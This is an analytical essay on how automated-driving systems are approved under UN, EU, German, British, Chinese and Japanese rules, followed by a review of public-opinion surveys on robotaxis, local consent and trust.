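A real weakness of the text is that it does not specify a crash rate at which an authority must refuse approval. Two manufacturers could have equally well-organised documents and very different crash rates. Draft guidance lets each company explain how it applies the human-driver standard and treats no method as better than another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance was unfinished when countries voted.

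A lenient authority could also affect other countries, because they would accept its approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, during the drafting, Switzerland asked whether requirements on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that receive approvals from abroad. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting approval. Manufacturers may therefore be tempted to apply wherever they expect the easiest examination. The dispute over the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance suggests that outsiders can find it hard to judge whether an examination was strict.

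The drafters' choice is still reasonable, but authorities could add a few compulsory tests, such as stopping for a child or staying out of closed lanes, without claiming that a pass proves the whole system safe. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, is similarly cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it calls the rules a beginning and says the true test will be experience on the road.

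### The European Union and Germany

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover uses such as driverless shuttles and automated parking, but not Level 3 cars, which fall under Regulation 157. A manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each model a year.

Unlike the UN text, these rules suggest a numerical target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the current American rate. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet the target. A full year's quota of 1,500 cars, driving day and night, would need more than two years to cover those hours. The target is therefore useful for planning but can't serve as a test before launch.

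In January 2026 the transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, told the European Parliament that the Commission was working to remove the limit of 1,500, but that it was far above the number of vehicles in use. The more immediate problem, according to the written exchange *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union* (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026), is that few member states have traffic laws that allow highly automated vehicles on their roads, so a company can have European approval for its vehicle and still be unable to use it in most of Europe.

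Germany, one of the exceptions, passed a law in 2021 that allows Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas. The federal vehicle authority first examines the vehicle, and the state concerned then decides whether the proposed area is suitable. The operator must also appoint a "technical supervisor", who can remotely switch the system off or authorise a manoeuvre the system proposes, but need not watch the car continuously. American federal law does not define such a role or duties for remote assistance.

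The German law has not produced a robotaxi industry on the American scale. It removed one legal obstacle, but a company still needs working software, a separate approval for each area and enough passengers to pay for the service.

### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 closely follows the Law Commissions' plan. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it requires ministers to set safety principles intended to make roads safer overall. The first requirement concerns how each vehicle drives, while the second leaves room to consider whether the technology shifts danger from one group to another.

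Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator has further duties, such as responding to breakdowns.

If a car driving itself on a motorway breaks the speed limit while its owner reads, the owner cannot be prosecuted for speeding, but the regulator can take action against the entity. If the car then signals the owner to take over and allows enough time, the owner's immunity ends when that time runs out. The owner remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

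Under an Act of 2018, a person injured in a crash does not have to prove a software fault to be paid. The vehicle's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which keeps the victim's claim separate from what might be a long technical dispute.

The 2024 Act also deals with two problems seen in the United States. A company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information, as Cruise did, and the Act restricts terms such as "self-driving" to authorised vehicles. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame.

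Very little of this has been tested in practice. The government planned to have the full system working in 2026, then postponed it to late 2027. It also announced that small commercial services without a safety driver could begin under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026, and Uber planned to take part in London. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that ministers still had to write detailed rules on approval, authorisation, operator licences and monitoring. He expects the UN standard to inform the technical approval, with the British system of responsibility added on top.

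### China and Japan

China requires government approval before a new car model goes on sale, and robotaxi companies also need permission from the cities where they operate. Even so, the country has some of the world's largest driverless fleets. China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News.

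China became stricter about driver assistance after a crash in March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance on was travelling at about 116 kilometres per hour when it reached roadworks on an expressway. The system warned the driver, who took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds later and three people died. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems could do and tightened control of software updates. In September, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance.

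In December 2025 the ministry let the carmakers Changan and BAIC put their first Level 3 models on selected roads, at up to 50 and 80 kilometres per hour respectively. It is now writing compulsory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that will build on the UN text but contain more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards may therefore include some of the specific tests that the UN drafters left out. They will also strengthen user training to prevent misuse.

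Japan approved Honda's Level 3 traffic-jam system in November 2020, before Germany approved such a system, and Honda leased out 100 cars equipped with it. Since April 2023, Japanese law has also allowed Level 4 services if the operator obtains a permit from the local public safety commission. The first service, in the town of Eiheiji, used small carts that followed a guide wire in the road at up to 12 kilometres per hour. One of them touched a parked bicycle in October 2023; nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service for several months. Japan also co-chaired the group that wrote the 2026 UN rules.

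### Safer cars, fewer cars, or both

Europe has far fewer driverless cars than the United States, and advance approval is probably part of the reason. Regulation 157 limited approved systems to 60 kilometres per hour for two years, and national traffic laws still keep approved vehicles off many roads. But China's large fleets suggest that a country can require advance approval without preventing rapid growth. Mercedes-Benz's withdrawal of Drive Pilot is weak evidence against advance approval, because the company dropped it in the United States too.

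It is much harder to tell whether approval has made cars safer. If 5,000 cars with a Level 3 system each used it for 500 miles a year, they would cover 2.5 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drove about every five days in early 2026. Even if none of the cars crashed, that distance would be too short to show much about safety.

Approval authorities could provide better evidence by publishing the faults they found and the changes they required. If examiners regularly discovered dangerous behaviour that a company had missed, that would be a strong argument for examining cars before launch. If they mostly asked for clearer documents, the benefit would be harder to see. Authorities could protect trade secrets by describing each fault in general terms.

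Another useful test would be to track the same software in countries with different rules. Waymo, for example, has announced plans for a service in London. If British examiners found a serious fault in software already carrying passengers in the United States, that would show that approval was useful, whereas passing the software unchanged after a long delay would count against the process.

Such a delay could do substantial harm. If 1,000 robotaxis replaced 50 million miles of human driving a year, they would prevent about 155 injury crashes annually at the injury-crash rates Waymo reports for its American cities. The number could be lower in Britain, where human drivers may crash less often. Even so, an examination that held back a safe fleet for two years would need to prevent a great deal of harm elsewhere to justify the wait.

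## Public opinion and local consent

A company with all its permits still needs passengers, and the cities where it wants to operate may resist. Most Americans remain wary of driverless cars, although robotaxis have carried paying passengers for years and Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers.

### A decade of surveys

AAA, the American motoring club, has asked drivers since 2016 how they feel about riding in a fully self-driving car. In recent surveys, drivers could say that they would be afraid, that they were unsure or that they would trust the car. In January 2025 AAA surveyed 888 drivers from a panel designed to represent American households, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points (Puma, 2025, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). With samples of that size, a change of less than about six points between two surveys could be due to chance.

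| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The first figure is approximate. Automotive Fleet gave it as three out of four drivers, while Fortune (2017) reported that the next year's figure, 78%, was unchanged.

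Fear of self-driving cars was falling before the Tempe crash. In January 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust the cars than a year earlier. The crash happened that March, and in May *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reported a ten-point rise in fear. A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, also in March, may have contributed to the rise.

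The Cruise crash did not increase fear of self-driving cars. Fear had already jumped 13 points by early 2023, months before the crash, and was slightly lower in the next survey. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, pointed to high-profile crashes when discussing the loss of trust, according to Teslarati (2024). Some of those crashes probably involved driver assistance. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* notes that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, so a Tesla crash could easily damage the reputation of robotaxis.

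*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports a separate survey of about 2,000 drivers a year, who first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. One question was how much they would trust each level "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis, buses and private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains, so they were not turning against all automation.

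The preference for Level 2 raises a safety concern because people supervise these systems badly. Drivers may prefer Level 2 because they feel in control. In 2025, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about a malfunction at Level 5, compared with 47% at Level 2.

The polling company YouGov asked Americans many of the same questions in late 2024 and again in May 2026. It drew each sample of about 1,100 adults from volunteers and weighted it to match the population.

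| | Late 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about driverless cars | 35% | 32% |
| Worried about their use | 70% | 69% |
| Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 65% | 61% |
| Would want to ride in one | 37% | 32% |
| Would allow driverless taxis in their own city or town | 32% | 31% |

Chance could explain each of these changes, even though Waymo's service grew several times over in those 17 months. YouGov found somewhat warmer attitudes in the 2024 poll than in September 2023, so the Cruise crash did not do lasting damage there either. Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming—for Everyone Else* reports a Gallup poll in which 31% thought driverless cars would be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018, but only 19% thought they were likely to own one within 20 years.

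### People who have ridden in one

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 5% said they had ridden in one (Pew Research Center, 2026). *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 40% of those riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else.

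A larger survey of 8,567 adults, taken at about the same time, found a similar gap. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala (2026) report that 72% of riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden.

Some of this gap exists because people choose whether to ride, as in the J.D. Power survey that Farrah cited, and those who do are not typical of the public. Batur and Pendyala found that 18% of people with graduate degrees had taken a ride, compared with 3% of those with some college or a two-year degree. The figure was 13% among adults aged 25 to 44 and 1% among those 65 and older.

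An invented example shows how much self-selection could explain. Suppose that 250 out of 1,000 people are comfortable with driverless cars from the start, and 50 of them take a ride. Of the 750 who are uncomfortable, 20 take a ride, and nobody in either group changes their mind. A survey would then find that 7% of people had ridden, and that 71% of riders (50 of 70) and 22% of non-riders (200 of 930) were comfortable, which almost exactly matches the real results.

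Riding in a self-driving car probably reassures some people, especially those who expected it to be frightening. To measure how many, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first trip, and preferably offer free rides to a random group.

Comparing places avoids part of the problem, since few people choose where to live based on robotaxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a January 2026 poll of more than 3,000 consumers, in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo may have chosen to start in cities where it expected support. Even in its service areas, only about 30% of parents would let their children ride.

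Having driverless cars nearby isn't enough by itself to win public trust. Waymo has operated in Los Angeles for years. Yet MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed by the University of Southern California in early 2026 doubted the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

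The lowest release threshold in the RAND model required self-driving cars to be 10% safer than the average driver. Psychologists have asked the public what threshold they would set.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They randomly assigned each person to judge either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, so nobody compared the two directly. Each person judged whether risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people were acceptable. From these answers, the researchers calculated that the risk from self-driving cars had to be four to five times lower than the risk from human drivers for as many people to accept it.

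In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, one of the researchers cautioned that a single survey was "not conclusive". Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. The average ratio for fatal crashes was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratio for injuries was lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

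The same study's findings are a good reason not to turn these answers into a legal standard. Half of the Korean participants would accept a yearly risk of death from human-driven vehicles of about 1 in 100,000, but the real risk in South Korea was more than eight times as high. In China it was about 90 times the level that half the participants accepted. People tolerate far more danger on the road than they call acceptable in a survey, presumably because they need to travel. The ratio between the risks they accept from the two kinds of vehicle is more informative than either absolute figure, but it is also based on what people say, and they might accept less safety once the cars were useful to them.

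In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated why people make such demands. In their first study, 1,745 Americans used a slider to show how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be for them to accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Everyone also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove as they did.

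The median answer to that last question was 66%. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. People who thought highly of their own driving demanded more from the car, and this predicted their answers better than age or sex did. At the higher safety levels, people were less willing to accept a self-driving car than an equally safe human driver, but at 10% and 50% the difference was too small to be reliable. Much of the demand for extra safety was not specific to self-driving cars, because people wanted a very safe human driver too.

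The slider had two weaknesses. It ran from 0 to 100, so people couldn't rate themselves as worse than average, and its midpoint may have suggested that 50% was a normal answer. A second study used percentile rankings instead and again found that people with a high opinion of their driving wanted safer self-driving cars. In the third, researchers tried to correct people's inflated opinions of themselves, and the paper concludes that such biases are "stubbornly hard to overcome".

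Some of this confidence could be justified, though not a median of 66%. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other nine tenths would crash 44% less often than average. A careful driver in that majority would be right to refuse a car that was only 10% safer than average. That weakens the case for selling cars at RAND's lowest threshold, because many buyers would already drive more safely than the car.

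Waymo's cars now appear to be as safe as the public says it wants, at least for injuries. Their 82% reduction in injury crashes makes them more than five times as safe per mile, while people in China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be 2.4 to 4.0 times as safe. Yet in May 2026, only 7% of Americans thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than one driven by an average person. Most people either have not heard about the crash record or do not believe it. An experiment by Liu, Wang and Vincent suggests that safety statistics may not be enough to win trust. They told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students still trusted the car's driving less, and this distrust, rather than fear, explained why they found its risks harder to accept.

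### Trust, riding and consent

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 Americans about trusting driverless cars, riding in them, and having cities limit them. People may ride in driverless cars despite distrusting them, or want their city to limit the cars even though they enjoy riding in them.

| Question | Favourable to driverless cars | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: which is safer to ride in now? | A driverless car: 7% | A car driven by an average person: 65% |
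| Willingness: would you want to ride in one? | Would: 32%; already have: 4% | Would not: 55% |
| Consent: should your city or town allow driverless taxis? | Support: 31% | Oppose: 51% |

Many more people would ride in a driverless car than believe it is safer. Those who would ride without believing this may be curious or want the convenience. In the survey, the most popular advantages of a driverless taxi were not having to tip (45%) and being able to get one at any hour (40%), while only 17% chose fewer accidents. Safety from other people, which crash statistics don't measure, also matters, and 29% chose a lower risk of harm from a human driver.

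Trust in self-driving cars and willingness to use them can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during the year while more of them considered using it.

Consent is a separate question from trust because it concerns other people's trips as well as one's own. Three quarters of the people Batur and Pendyala surveyed wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Riders were roughly three times as likely as non-riders to trust the technology, but about equally likely to want communities to have a say. Companies that expect local opposition to fade as people try the cars may therefore be only partly right, since riding in them may increase trust without reducing the demand for local consent.

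### The fights over local control

Worry about driverless cars is highest in the Northeast, the region robotaxis reached last. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 44% of people there were very worried about them, twice the share in the West.

In August 2025, New York City gave Waymo its first permit to test there, with a trained specialist at the wheel. State law did not allow a driverless taxi service. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited services outside the city if companies could show local support. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance opposed robotaxis. Hochul withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

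Waymo mapped Boston's streets in 2025 with people driving the cars. City councillors responded with a proposal to study the effects of driverless cars before allowing them, and to require a human safety operator in each one. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, backed the proposal.

Cities in California have limited power over robotaxis because the state issues the permits. After a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco, in October 2025, Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called for the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow robotaxis. The SELF DRIVE Act could further weaken local control.

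The unions' main concern is job losses, and the public shares it. In a Pew survey that University of California San Diego researchers analysed, about 85% of 4,631 adults expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the income gap (KPBS, 2026). The answers date from late 2021, before most Americans could have seen a robotaxi (HealthDay, 2026). But in YouGov's 2026 poll, 59% still named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions.

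Even a perfectly safe robotaxi would replace a driver, so no safety test can resolve that objection. Unions often argue on safety grounds for requiring a safety operator in each car, and an operator could help passengers or talk to police. The requirement is less convincing as a way to prevent crashes, since the Tempe crash happened with an operator in the car. It would also remove most of the savings that make robotaxis attractive to companies. Legislators who want to protect drivers' incomes could openly debate retraining, compensation or a slower rollout instead of treating these as questions of vehicle safety.

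Disability advocates have some of the best arguments both for and against driverless taxis. The taxis can let blind people travel alone without the risk that a driver will refuse a guide dog, and the National Federation of the Blind has supported the technology for this reason. Wheelchair users have benefited less. Waymo's Jaguars have no ramp, so people who cannot leave their wheelchairs have had to use vans with human drivers. Some passengers also need someone to help them to the door. A city could make accessible vehicles a condition of service, which would address the complaint about wheelchair access better than a ban.

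Fire departments mainly object to cars that block their work, a problem NHTSA has since recognised across the industry. Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan asked for more data on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). City governments want similar data and some control over their own streets.

There is a reasonable case for letting cities decide where self-driving cars may stop and when they must stay away, while a state or national authority judges whether the cars are safe. Local officials know which streets flood and where fire engines need to turn, but they may know little about software. The case against also giving cities a veto is that a ban affects commuters from the suburbs and residents who cannot drive. This arrangement would not satisfy people who reject the cars altogether, because they are asking for a political decision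 and a safety certificate gives them no say in it.

### Vandalism

Some people have attacked the cars. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo and set it on fire. In June 2025, people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. InsideEVs reported in December 2026 that a man in Denver had been throwing eggs at Waymo's cars for months.

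These attacks are poor evidence of what the public thinks. The Los Angeles protests were about immigration, and an unoccupied car full of cameras may have been just a convenient target. A few determined people can also do a lot of damage even if most residents are indifferent. But vandalism is also a safety problem, because people can surround a robotaxi with a passenger inside and the car will not drive into them. A regulator could reasonably ask how a company would get that passenger out.

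### Does approval raise trust?

In YouGov's 2026 survey, 71% of respondents favoured more regulation and 6% wanted less. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that a poll in Texas, where companies had long faced light regulation, found support for self-driving vehicles as well as for stronger safety standards and more accountability. However, people who want stricter rules may not feel reassured once those rules exist.

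People in places with stricter rules are not noticeably more trusting of self-driving cars. California requires robotaxi companies to get permission from two agencies, yet most people in Los Angeles County still doubt the cars' safety. Britain passed a detailed law in 2024, but YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities surveyed, with 73% uneasy. That comparison is weak because the British approval system is not yet fully working and few Britons have seen a driverless taxi. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found most Londoners uncomfortable too, although they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human drivers.

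A more basic problem is that few people follow approvals. In May 2026, 40% of Americans did not know whether driverless taxis were available in their state, so they were unlikely to know which agency had examined them. Crashes get far more attention, and the increase in fear after the Tempe crash is the clearest sign in the surveys that an event changed people's minds. Riding in a driverless car probably improves people's opinions, but by less than the gap between riders and non-riders suggests. Approval may affect opinion mostly by preventing some of the crashes that frighten people.

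Researchers could cheaply test the direct effect of an independent safety check on public support. They would describe the same robotaxi service to two random groups, tell only one group that independent engineers had examined the car before launch, and ask both whether they would allow the service in their city. With about 1,400 people in each group, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 31% to 36%.
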